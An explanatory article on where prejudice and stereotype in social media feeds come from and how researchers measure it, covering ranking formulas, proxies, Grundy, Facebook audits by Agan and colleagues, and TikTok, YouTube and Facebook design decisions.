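# Human prejudice and stereotype in recommended feeds: where the bias comes from and how it is measured

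## How feeds are ranked and what bias in them means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. They also choose which accounts these services suggest following and many of the advertisements between posts. They exist because people publish far more than anyone can look at. Most users scroll through a small part of what is available, so a post that would reach thousands of readers near the top may reach almost none three hundred places further down.

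Researchers and regulators have asked whether feeds treat people differently by race, gender, religion, age and similar traits, known in discrimination law as protected attributes, and where any difference comes from. Answering that requires some knowledge of how feeds are ranked and some care with the word "bias", which people use for several different things.

### One refresh of a feed

Each time someone opens or refreshes a feed, the platform builds a new list of posts. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosopher's study of what feeds do to their users, describes this process in four stages, following Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. First, moderation software removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining posts, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest this user. Ranking scores each of the 500. Re-ranking then adjusts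 the order based on how the posts fit together, for instance to break up a run of posts by one author.

X provides the most public detail because it is the only large social network that publishes parts of its code. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the document that accompanies the code, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from a platform-wide search of posts by accounts they don't follow. Filters then remove unsuitable posts, and a model predicts how likely the person is to engage with each remaining post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) lists the next steps as a weighted score, an adjustment for variety among authors, and the final selection.

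Engagement here means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The model estimates a separate probability for each kind. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the version X used in 2023. That model used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate the probabilities of responses such as replies, reposts, likes, clicks on the author's profile and negative reactions. In January 2026, X replaced it with a model adapted from its language model Grok, but kept adding up the predictions.

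The adding up produces the ranking score, the number by which the feed orders posts. Brown reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in which P stands for a predicted probability:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

In a hypothetical example, two posts compete for the top place in one person's feed. One is a neighbour's photograph of a street festival, and the other is a complaint about families from abroad who have moved into the area. Viewing time and the three penalties are equal for both posts, so their ranking depends only on likes, comments and shares.

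| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score if a comment weighs 3 | Score if a comment weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Complaint about newcomers | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The complaint ranks first when comments have a weight of 3, but the photograph ranks first when the weight is cut to 1, even though the predictions are the same. Any weight above 2.2 puts the complaint first. A predicted comment adds the same amount to the score whether its writer would support the complaint or object to it.

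Platforms do make large changes to such weights. In the weights it published in August 2026, X cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade press report, says that a copied link carried 40 times the weight of a like in the same release. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the same code, points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or replies a post receives. A real like changes the score only by changing what the model predicts.

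Negative terms in the score move posts down the feed. If a classifier put the complaint's chance of being clickbait 0.02 higher than the photograph's, the complaint would lose 0.20 points and fall to 0.34, behind the photograph even at the higher comment weight. Predicted annoyance can lower a post's score in the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* found a heavy weight on negative feedback, such as "not interested", in the code that Twitter released in 2023. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts five further adjustments that X now makes after adding up the terms, including one that compresses the scores of posts whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones and one that spreads places in the feed among authors.

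The code X has published gives outsiders only a partial view of how its feed is ranked. At the 2023 release, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone could now work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (*A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026). Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged that release authentic but "highly redacted". The computer scientist John Thickstun also called the January 2026 code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The working weights were released after Thickstun spoke, and they address part of the complaint. They still reveal little about what a given person will see, because that depends on predictions learned from the behaviour of a very large number of users. The public has much less information about other platforms.

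### Where the predictions come from

The system can make a prediction from how similar people engaged with similar posts, even if a post is ten minutes old and the person seeing it has never met its author.

One old method, collaborative filtering, recommends to a person what people with similar behaviour engaged with. Suppose Amira and Joan have both watched the same three videos on repairing bicycles, and Joan then watches one about welding. The system offers Amira the welding video because their viewing overlaps. It needs no information about what the video contains or who Amira is.

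With millions of people and posts, comparing everyone's history directly becomes unwieldy, so engineers represent each person and post with an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar people or posts lie close together. In a simplified example with two numbers per list, Amira's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), the welding video's is (0.8, 0.2), and a make-up tutorial's is (0.1, 0.9). The system scores a match by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results, which gives Amira 0.74 with the welding video and 0.18 with the tutorial. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them over many recorded views and clicks until high scores correspond to actual engagement. Real embeddings are far longer, and nobody labels what each position represents.

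No one has recorded in this system that Amira is a woman. But if men and women on the platform watch different things, some combination of those unlabelled numbers will track gender fairly well. A proxy is information that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. Feeds contain many proxies, such as language, neighbourhood, accounts followed and the time of day someone is online.

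A single proxy can be strongly linked to membership in a group. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 users, 100 belong to a religious minority. Sixty of those 100 follow a page that lists fasting times, as do 20 of the other 900. The minority therefore makes up 75 percent of the page's 80 followers, but only 10 percent of all users. A rule that gives followers of the page fewer job posts would mostly affect the minority without mentioning religion. It would also affect 20 people outside the minority and miss 40 within it, which is one reason proxy effects are hard to spot from individual cases. If the rule used a few more signals of this kind, deleting the "religion" field from the database would achieve very little.

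Many systems keep demographic fields. Brown notes that ranking models typically use age, gender, location and language alongside people's networks, though behaviour counts for most. Demographic data are most tempting to use when a user is new and has no history, which engineers call the cold start problem. The first well-known solution relied on stereotypes, which was also the term used for them.

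### Grundy, the librarian that used stereotypes

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that suggested novels and was by many accounts the first recommender system. She modelled it on a librarian who forms a quick impression of a stranger (Rich, 1979, *User Modeling via Stereotypes*). Grundy asked for a name and a few words of self-description, and each answer could trigger a stereotype, which Rich defined as a cluster of characteristics that tend to occur together. Each characteristic had a value and a certainty rating.

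In Rich's sample conversation, a user types his name, John Greene, and the program, Grundy, activates its MAN stereotype, which includes tolerance for violence, a taste for suspense and fast plots, and a dislike of romance. "Jewish" is one of several words John uses to describe himself, and from it Grundy infers that he is politically liberal. It then offers him a novel about a Catholic girl who nearly becomes a nun, which he declines. In another example, a woman tells Grundy that she is a feminist and an intellectual. Her first name has triggered the WOMAN stereotype, and because of it the program sets her tolerance for violence at −5, the bottom of the scale.

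The program worked modestly well when Rich watched 23 people use it. With the user model switched on, they thought 102 of 141 suggestions (72 percent) sounded good, compared with 54 of 114 (47 percent) when books were drawn at random. The comparison tests the whole model, including everything people had said about themselves, so it cannot show how much the guesses from a first name contributed.

Rich recognized this danger and thought learning would address it. It would be wrong to "bias a system forever with the prejudices of its designer", Rich wrote, although even those prejudices would probably be better than having no model at all. Grundy therefore adjusted its stereotypes as users accepted or rejected books, and its MAN stereotype came to predict less interest in suspense. Rich hoped that later systems would avoid the designer's prejudices by deriving new stereotypes from user data.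 Modern feeds do roughly that, though their stereotypes have no names. Much of the current debate among researchers is about whether this removed the prejudice or only changed its source. Rich also noticed that a program's early guesses have more effect than later ones because they steer the conversation that follows.

### Prejudice, stereotype and skew

Prejudice is an attitude of hostility or disregard that people hold towards others because of the group they belong to. A stereotype is a belief or association that ties a characteristic to a group, as Grundy tied violence to men. It may be flattering, and it may be right on average but wrong about a particular person. Statistical skew is only a measured difference, such as when one group's posts get fewer views or one group of viewers sees fewer posts of some kind.

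A feed can be skewed without any prejudice or stereotype. For example, an app might make no predictions and show the newest posts first. If its users were most active on Friday evenings, when observant Jewish authors have put their phones away for the Sabbath, those authors' latest posts would sit below hours of newer material and get fewer views than everyone else's. This would happen even if nobody bore them ill will and the software held no information about Jews, even by proxy. Someone might still think the arrangement unfair and want it changed, but view counts alone cannot settle whether it is unfair.

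Definitions of bias differ on this point. Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias*, counts unjust and discriminatory outcomes as bias, along with inaccurate or "otherwise disparate" ones, which would include the Friday gap. Much of the field builds on Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on bias in computer systems, which considers a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. This excludes regular errors with no unfair result and injustices that the system does not repeat. The narrower definition is more useful for feeds because it separates measuring a difference from judging whether it is unfair.

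Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and enters through the people and institutions behind a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. Emergent bias appears when a system is used with people or in circumstances it was not built for. Grundy is an example of how each can enter a system, whether or not anyone was treated unfairly. The link from "Jewish" to "liberal" came from ideas already in circulation. The program did not recognise three of the first seven words John chose to describe himself, so it relied more on his first name. And the MAN stereotype, written for American men in general, was applied to a group made up largely of intellectuals.

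### Who can be wronged, and how

The ranking of a feed affects viewers, authors and the people portrayed in posts. Viewers may miss something useful or be shown something degrading. Authors may lose exposure, which is the attention that they or their posts can expect from their places in people's feeds. The people portrayed may not even have an account. For example, a family filmed in the street and mocked in a popular clip is affected by the clip's ranking, but the system has no record of the family's behaviour to learn from. The interests of these groups can conflict, as when a system learns that a viewer prefers posts by people of the same background and produces a feed that satisfies the viewer but reduces the readership of authors from other backgrounds.

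Researchers distinguish allocative harm from representational harm. Allocative harm is an unequal share of something valuable. If a feed shows a post about electricians' apprenticeships mostly to men, some women who would have applied never hear about them. Representational harm is a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group, or its absence from view. If nearly every recommended clip that features Roma people is about theft, the feed is demeaning even if every clip is genuine and no one loses a job or a reader. Counting views can reveal the apprenticeship problem, but someone has to look at what the clips contain to find the Roma one. People also disagree about how much unequal exposure is acceptable in either case.

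Researchers who agree on these terms still disagree about where the skew in real feeds comes from. Some attribute it to users, whose clicks and viewing time express prejudices that a system trained on engagement then reproduces. Others attribute it mainly to designers, who choose what to predict, how much a comment counts in the ranking and which posts to demote. A third group points to training data, since models that learn from text and images, including the large language models that now choose or order posts in some feeds, can pick up stereotypes before any user has clicked. Still others argue that group sizes, social networks and early popularity can produce skew without any prejudice. Sceptics reply that much of the reported skew reflects what people actually prefer, or measurement errors.

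## The view that feeds learn prejudice from users' behaviour

One explanation for skew in feeds is that they learn it from users' quick reactions. People tend to be more prejudiced when they react quickly than when they stop to think, and much of the behaviour a feed learns from is quick, such as liking a post, pausing over a photograph or scrolling past. A system trained on such behaviour may learn a stronger prejudice than its users would accept in themselves. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) develops this view in detail and tests it in experiments with a list of films and in audits (systematic tests of what a system does) of Facebook in the United States and India.

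The argument is part of a wider criticism of recommender systems, which often predict one thing, such as a click, while their builders hope for another, such as a match with what the person wants (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023, *The Inversion Problem*). The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a person at a breakfast buffet who takes the doughnut when thinking fast but the banana when thinking slowly. A caterer who only counted what people took would order more doughnuts. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, add that the problem is not technical, because the algorithms are accurate but behaviour is a poor guide to preference when psychological biases affect it.

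Agan and colleagues apply this to own-group favouritism, the tendency to prefer people who share one's race, religion or other trait over those who do not (the out-group). It takes very little to produce. In an experiment they describe, the psychologist Henri Tajfel told teenage boys that he had grouped them by their taste in abstract art, although he had grouped them at random. The boys gave up some reward for their own group to widen its lead over the other. Such favouritism need not involve hostility, so it is milder than much of what people call prejudice.

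Americans now admit to far less prejudice in surveys than they once did. Psychologists have found in many studies that quick responses remain more biased than considered ones, though they still dispute whether the best-known test of quick responses, the Implicit Association Test, predicts how people behave. Agan and colleagues call considered choices "preferences" for convenience, but concede that nobody can know for certain what a person truly prefers and that considered choices can also be prejudiced. They predict that a system trained on quicker behaviour will favour users' own group more than a system trained on slower behaviour.

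*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) treats it as settled that the clicks and views feeds learn from disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. When Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 American adults, people reported thinking much more carefully about some actions than others on the same platform. A ranking score that adds up predicted viewing time, likes and comments therefore mixes quite different kinds of behaviour.

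### From a small penalty to a gap in rank

In the model that Agan and colleagues propose, each post has a utility u for a given user, which stands for how much the user would value it on reflection. Whether the user clicks also depends on a penalty b, which applies if the author belongs to the out-group (g = 1) but not if the author belongs to the own-group (g = 0). The penalty is larger when the user acts quickly. The paper prints the relationship as:

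probability of a click = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

The logistic function converts any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 percent, and negative numbers become lower probabilities.

As printed, the formula has a flaw. The penalty multiplies utility, so it lowers clicks only when utility is positive. But people click on far fewer than half of the posts they see, which in this formula means that utility is usually negative. With a utility of −1.5 and a penalty of 0.1, an own-group post would get a click 18.2 percent of the time and an out-group post 20.6 percent of the time. The penalty would help the authors it is meant to hurt. Subtracting the penalty gives the behaviour that the researchers describe in words:

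probability of a click = logistic(u − b × g)

The number in brackets is now the log-odds of a click, the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. In this hypothetical example, the user values all three posts equally:

| Post | Penalty | Log-odds | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-group author | none | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Out-group author, user takes time | 0.1 | −1.6 | 16.8% |
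| Out-group author, user in a hurry | 0.2 | −1.7 | 15.4% |

Gaps this small would be hard to notice in one person's behaviour. Suppose an unhurried user sees many pairs of posts, one by an own-group author and one by an out-group author. The user clicks on both posts or neither in about 71 percent of pairs, only on the own-group post in 15.2 percent, and only on the out-group post in 13.7 percent.

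A feed, however, ranks posts by predicted clicks, and each prediction is roughly an average over many past cases with the same features. An own-group post with a predicted rate of 18.2 percent therefore always ranks above an otherwise identical out-group post at 16.8 percent. In a list of 20 such posts, ten from each group, the own-group posts take places 1 to 10 and the out-group posts 11 to 20, an average gap of ten places. The gap would be the same if the predicted rates were 18.2 and 18.1 percent, because the size of the difference doesn't affect the order.

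Real posts also differ in topic, age and other ways. Out-group posts on popular topics will rank above dull posts by own-group authors, and the gap will shrink. How far it shrinks depends on how much other information the system has for predicting clicks.

Averaging can also spread the penalty to users who do not share it. Suppose half of a platform's users have the hurried penalty of 0.2 and the other half have none. If the system pools their behaviour, it predicts a click rate of about 16.8 percent for out-group posts, which slightly underestimates how attractive those posts are to the unprejudiced half. The system can do this without a record of anyone's race or religion, as long as it has proxies for them.

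### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan and colleagues tested the model's first step with a list of 42 films. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, such as "Amanda A." The names suggested a race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to films at random, so a preference for some names over others could not come from the films themselves. Participants saw three films at a time and had to choose four in total, knowing they would get a link to watch one of them. About half had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The others had five minutes, were warned that this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds.

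The first study had 981 participants. Those with plenty of time chose films from out-group recommenders 17.8 percent of the time, and films from own-group recommenders, who shared their race or gender, 1.4 percentage points more often. Under time pressure the gap was 3.1 points. The paper's regression table gives slightly different figures, with a gap of 0.9 points for people who had time and an increase of 2.1 points under pressure. The standard error of that increase is 1.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation but still a real possibility. The time pressure was also fairly mild, since hurried participants spent an average of 3.8 minutes on the task and the others spent 5.7.

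The researchers then trained two small recommender systems on these choices, one on the hurried participants and one on the unhurried. Each system used ten facts, including the participant's age, race and education, whether the film was in the participant's favourite genre, and the recommender's apparent race and gender. When both systems ranked films for the same new participants, the one trained on hurried choices put own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than out-group ones, compared with about 1 place higher for the one trained on unhurried choices.

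Participants may have used names as a clue to whether they would like a film. The researchers reply that names would then also have mattered to people with plenty of time, and say that names did not matter to them. But the unhurried group did show a gap, though a less certain one. People with time could also read the reviews, while hurried people had less information, so sensibly using names as a shortcut might produce the same pattern as an automatic bias.

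The second study recruited 753 white men, which made the own-group easier to define. An out-group recommender was always a woman with a Black or Hispanic name. The study did not reproduce the result for choices. The men favoured own-group recommenders by 0.8 points when they had time and by 0.5 points when they were hurried. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, but the study was too imprecise to rule out gaps of 2.5 and 2.2 points respectively. Yet the systems trained on these choices ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 1.9 places after unhurried choices and 3.3 places after hurried ones.

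Agan and colleagues conclude that a system can enlarge a bias too small to detect in users' choices. In their supporting simulation, with 500 observations, the average p-value, which indicates how easily chance alone could produce the gap, was 0.122 for clicks and 0.015 for predicted clicks.

That comparison is misleading. The predictions reproduce the gap in the sample and remove only the scatter around it, so even a gap that arose by chance looks precise. If the simulation had no true difference between the groups, the same test on predicted clicks would still give a significant result in about 70 percent of samples of that size. Some of the 3.3 places may therefore be noise that the system learned from a limited number of choices. Users of that ranking would still see out-group recommenders lower down, but in that case prejudice would be only part of the reason.

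### Auditing Facebook in two countries

Agan and colleagues studied two working Facebook systems. News Feed ranked posts and learned largely from quick reactions, while People You May Know suggested new friends and learned from decisions about whom to add. On all nine measures in a survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations on a simple average of the measures. If quick behaviour is the source of bias, News Feed should favour users' own group more than People You May Know does.

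Between March and October 2020, interviewers watched over Zoom as 662 American users scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feeds. For each post by a person, the users rated how much they wanted to see it, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewers noted each author's apparent race without telling the users. A group of 436 users then went through 60 friend suggestions in a similar way. The researchers repeated the audit with 200 recruits in India, where they defined groups by religion (mostly Hindu or Muslim), which they judged from names.

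In the results below, a positive number means that own-group posts or people appeared nearer the top than out-group ones that the user had rated the same. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true figure probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate.

| Sample | News Feed, places | Friend suggestions, places |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
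| United States, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.42) | 0.35 (0.45) |
| India, by religion | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

News Feed favoured users' own group in both countries, while the friend suggestions showed no detectable gap in either. The contrast between the two systems is clear for the American users as recruited, but they were younger, more often female and much more often Asian than American adults. After reweighting to correct for this, the friend suggestions could favour users' own group by as much as 1.2 places, which would match News Feed. The contrast is also uncertain in India, where the two estimates differ by 0.96 places, with a standard error of about 0.53 if they are independent. That difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold.

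For American users, a gap of 1.19 places in a list of 60 made own-group posts 2.2 percentage points more likely to appear in the first ten places, where the average chance was 18.3 percent. The effect was larger near the top. *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms* (Davenport, 2022), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, reports that own-group posts were up to 25 percent more likely to reach the first five places. In India, the own-group advantage in the first ten places was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

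The gap looks larger when compared with the effect of users' preferences. A post that a user rated one standard deviation higher, a substantial difference, ranked only 1.69 places higher. Among American users, own-group posts in the least-wanted quarter ranked higher on average than out-group posts in the next quarter up. That comparison partly reflects how weakly rank depended on users' ratings in general. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, Davenport put the match between ratings and rank at 0.11 for own-group posts and 0.07 for out-group posts.

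The users' ratings showed almost no own-group favouritism. Out-group posts were about as likely as own-group posts to fall into each quarter of the ratings. According to Agan and colleagues, the most straightforward explanation is that a system that learns from quick decisions can become biased even if its users express no bias when asked.

### Other explanations for the Facebook gap

The audits depend on interviewers' impressions of race, which can be wrong. In 85 percent of cases, their impressions of the users exactly matched the users' own descriptions, but their impressions of the authors were not checked this way. Random errors usually make a gap look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created the gap the audits found. The interviewers also did not know what the study was for.

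Users might instead have hidden a preference for their own group. An opening survey asked for their race, among other details, but the researchers did not tell them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 users asked about its purpose guessed it. Hiding a preference would also have required keeping a mental tally across dozens of posts. A greater problem is that users may not have considered their ratings carefully. They rated up to 60 posts in a row during a call that lasted about an hour and usually included other tasks. If they rated quickly, the ratings are a weak measure of what they would want on reflection, although Agan and colleagues would also use such ratings to correct the ranking.

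For friend suggestions, the interviewers asked how familiar the suggested person was, not whether the user wanted to add them. The result therefore compares people whom users knew equally well, whereas the News Feed result compares posts that users wanted equally. The friend-suggestion test would not detect a system that suggested too few of the out-group people a user would like to meet.

Close relationships could also explain the gap. People react more to those they are close to, and many people's closest friends and relatives share their race or religion. A feed that learned to put close contacts first would favour users' own group even if users never reacted to race. The researchers checked this for relatives with a smaller group of users, and the gap for posts by non-relatives was still 1.16 places. They did not report a similar check for close friends. The users' ratings may capture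 some of the difference in closeness, but probably not all.

News Feed and People You May Know also differed in purpose, in the information they used and in the number of candidates they had to sort. Davenport acknowledges that comparing them is "obviously not a perfectly controlled experiment". The researchers could not see which behaviour Facebook used for training or how much weight each kind had. Their audits establish fairly well that News Feed favoured own-group posts in 2020 more than users' ratings would explain. The evidence that quick reactions were the cause is much weaker and rests mainly on the first film study.

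Nobody seems to have repeated the Facebook audits. The study by Agan and colleagues appears to have no journal version, and EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, still listed it as a working paper in May 2026.

### The double penalty

Out-group posts face what Agan and colleagues call a double penalty when a feed ranks them lower and its users are also less inclined to click on them. Suppose that under a neutral ranking, half of a platform's users would see a post and 18.2 percent of those would click on it, giving 9.1 clicks per 100 users. If a biased ranking cuts the share who see the post to 40 percent, and users' bias when hurried cuts the click rate to 15.4 percent, only 6.2 clicks remain. Clicks fall by about a third, although neither bias alone would reduce them by more than a fifth.

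A third film study tested this directly with 757 white men, all under time pressure. Some saw the films in random order. The others saw them ranked by the system trained on hurried choices from the second study, which placed own-group recommendations 8.3 places higher than out-group ones, about the same advantage as it gave films in the participant's favourite genre. With the random order, participants chose own-group recommendations 0.9 percentage points more often, a gap that could easily be chance. With the system's order, the gap was 3.6 points. People who scan a list from the top evidently pick more of the items placed there. The instructions may also have contributed, because only the second group was told that the order reflected what they would like most.

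The Facebook evidence for a double penalty comes from comparing three sets of posts. Own-group authors wrote 44.7 percent of the posts that American users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in their feeds, and 59.9 percent of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues interpret the first increase as the feed's bias and the second as the users' additional bias.

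The first two of these shares come from 654 users and the third from only 102. The same paper also reports that 60.1 percent of all posts by people in the audited feeds had own-group authors, so a share of 59.9 percent among users' reactions shows no favouritism.

The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the 50.5 percent counts every post in the first ten places, including those by companies, which have no race. The paper's other counts imply that people of the user's own race wrote about 50 percent of all posts in those places, but about 63 percent of the posts written by people. If users seldom react to companies' posts, much of the rise from 50.5 to 59.9 percent may reflect only a preference for reacting to people.

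Davenport avoids some of this difficulty by measuring each share against a base rate. On that measure, own-group posts were over-represented by 50 to 100 percent more among users' reactions than near the top of the feed. This result comes from the same small group of users and has wide margins of error. The third film study is better evidence because participants saw the two orders at random. But it covers only one round of choices, so it does not show what would happen if a system also learned from the new choices.

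### Biased followers and popular creators

Small biases among viewers could build up over months for people who publish on a platform. *Group Fairness for Content Creators* (Ionescu, Hannak and Pagan, 2023) examines the roles of human and algorithmic bias when a platform recommends what is already popular. Early success then brings exposure, which brings more success. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) calls this the Matthew effect, or "rich-get-richer", and notes that it persists even when platforms encourage more varied recommendations, such as new content.

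A hypothetical case shows how a slight bias could grow in this way. Two cooks post equally good videos, and each starts with 100 followers. Each week, the platform shows a cook's videos to ten new people for every follower the cook has. Five percent of these viewers follow the first cook, but only 4.5 percent follow the second, because some hesitate over a foreign name. After one week the cooks have 150 and 145 followers. After ten weeks they have about 5,770 and 4,110, so the first cook's audience is about 40 percent larger.

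If the platform had instead shown each cook to 1,000 new people every week regardless of popularity, the same viewer bias would have left them with 600 and 550 followers after ten weeks, a difference of 9 percent.

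## The view that designers' rules and goals build bias in

The two cooks' viewers were equally biased under both arrangements, but the gap between the cooks' audiences depended heavily on how the platform distributed exposure. Some scholars therefore look for the source of bias in staff decisions, such as which posts to exclude, what to reward and which judgements to leave to software.

The best-known version of this argument is about Google's search engine. *Algorithms of Oppression* (Noble, 2018) discusses a 2013 United Nations advertising campaign that printed real Google search suggestions over women's mouths, including that women should stay at home. The campaign treated the suggestions as evidence of what the public believed. Noble objects that this blames users and ignores the search engine.

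In 2011 Noble searched for "black girls" while looking for activities for her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. She got a page full of pornography, even though she had read a good deal of Black feminist writing on the same laptop. By August 2012 Google had changed its algorithm and pornography no longer led the results for that phrase, though the results for Latina and Asian girls were still bad. The public's clicks are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so Google could probably have prevented the result earlier.

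Noble accepts that clicks affect results, but she argues that Google chose to rank by popularity and to sell prominence to advertisers, and that ranking by popularity lets a majority decide how a minority appears. She also points to library catalogues, whose headings misrepresented women, Black people, Jews and Roma even though the catalogues did not learn from clicks. Because she studied Google from the outside, she could not separate the effect of its code from the effect of clicks or of what was on the web. Leaked documents and companies' own studies provide more direct evidence about feeds.

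### TikTok's instructions to moderators

Until at least September 2019, TikTok instructed its moderators to limit the reach of disabled people. *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* (Köver and Reuter, 2019), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, described the rules using internal documents and a source with knowledge of the company's moderation.

TikTok's rules covered people it considered especially likely to be bullied. Moderators marked disabled people's videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country where they were uploaded. A video from Germany could reach at most 5.5 million people instead of about a billion. Some videos got a stricter tag, "Auto R", when reviewed after 6,000 to 10,000 views. Once these videos passed a set number of views, they dropped out of the For You feed, the ranked feed shown when the app opens. The examples given for this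 tag were facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether someone in a 15-second clip had such a condition.

TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos automatically got the stricter cap. Some wrote about disability or autism on their accounts. Others were fat, and many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

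The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* (2020) includes another document, in which the company told moderators to keep certain videos out of new users' For You feeds. The grounds included "ugly facial looks", dwarfism, "too many wrinkles" and an obvious beer belly. Slums and dilapidated housing were also grounds for exclusion, though beautiful rural scenery was exempt, and moderators were to check people's homes for cracks in the wall.

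These rules affected the feed independently of the ranking score. An excluded video could not appear in the feed, however many likes or comments the model predicted for it. Moderators judged disability directly, so the system did not need a proxy for it.

TikTok told Köver and Reuter that it had meant to counteract bullying, that the approach was never a long-term solution, and that it had since adopted more nuanced rules. It gave The Intercept a similar explanation and said the rules on appearance were already out of use when the journalists obtained them. The Intercept's sources said those rules were in use until at least late 2019. The document on appearance justifies the rules on the grounds that such videos could "decrease the short-term new user retention rate", and it does not mention bullying.

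That reason makes it harder to separate designers' bias from users' bias, because the rule's designers were guessing that ugly or poor people would put off new users. They acted on this assumed prejudice before any user had shown it. The anti-bullying rules had a kinder purpose but a similar effect. Constantin Grosch of AbilityWatch, a German disability group, argued that measures against bullying should restrict the bullies rather than their victims.

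The documents are strong evidence that staff deliberately built bias into the feed, since TikTok did not deny that the rules had existed. They are much weaker evidence of how many people lost viewers or how many views those people lost. One woman on the list of special users had more than 22,000 followers. The reported rules concern disability, appearance and poverty much more than race or religion.

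Outsiders cannot easily tell which instructions TikTok's moderators follow now. In 2020 the company's public guidelines contained no sign of the rules in the leaked documents, so today's public guidelines would not settle the question.

### YouTube's filter for mature videos

YouTube's case is different because its stated policy was not to filter by sexual orientation. Restricted Mode, which it introduced in 2010, is an optional setting for schools, libraries and others who want to avoid videos on mature topics. In March 2017, LGBTQ creators complained that it was hiding their work. YouTube first replied that videos on LGBTQ topics were available in Restricted Mode, but that some on health, politics and sexuality might not be.

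YouTube apologised within days. In *Restricted Mode* (2017), it acknowledged that the system sometimes misjudged context, and it named some of the videos wrongly hidden, including "Coming Out To Grandma" and "Her Vows". It added that only about 1.5 percent of daily views came from people using the setting. In April, YouTube announced in *An update on Restricted Mode* (2017) that its engineers had fixed a fault and made 12 million more videos available, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content.

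A filter can treat groups differently even when its designers intend the opposite. Suppose a filter scores each video for sexual content and hides anything above 0.5. A wedding video of a man and a woman scores 0.4. If the word "gay" in a title adds 0.2, a similar video of two men with that word in its title scores 0.6 and is hidden. Classifiers can learn such associations from labelled examples, but staff still decide what counts as mature, where to set the threshold and whether creators can appeal. YouTube had no form for reporting wrongly hidden videos until April 2017.

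Staff also decide which of a filter's mistakes matter more. A school may prefer a filter that hides a hundred harmless videos to one that lets a violent video through. Such a filter is more likely to hide harmless videos by people whose ordinary subjects resemble what it is meant to block. Under YouTube's 2017 criteria, videos with specific details of war or deadly political conflict might be unavailable even without graphic images. A rule like that would hide more videos by people living through a war, whatever group they belonged to.

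Hundreds of thousands of LGBTQ videos would be between 2 and 8 percent of the 12 million that the filter wrongly hid. Without knowing what share of all YouTube videos had LGBTQ content, nobody can say whether the filter hid such videos disproportionately. Some of the wrongly hidden videos, such as a sketch about a BBC interview, had nothing to do with sexuality. The individual examples are better evidence of unfairness than the total. Some creators later took YouTube to court over their complaints.

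### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that News Feed would aim to help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that this was better for well-being than passively watching videos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report, describes internal documents that showed another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

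The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions" and measured it in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

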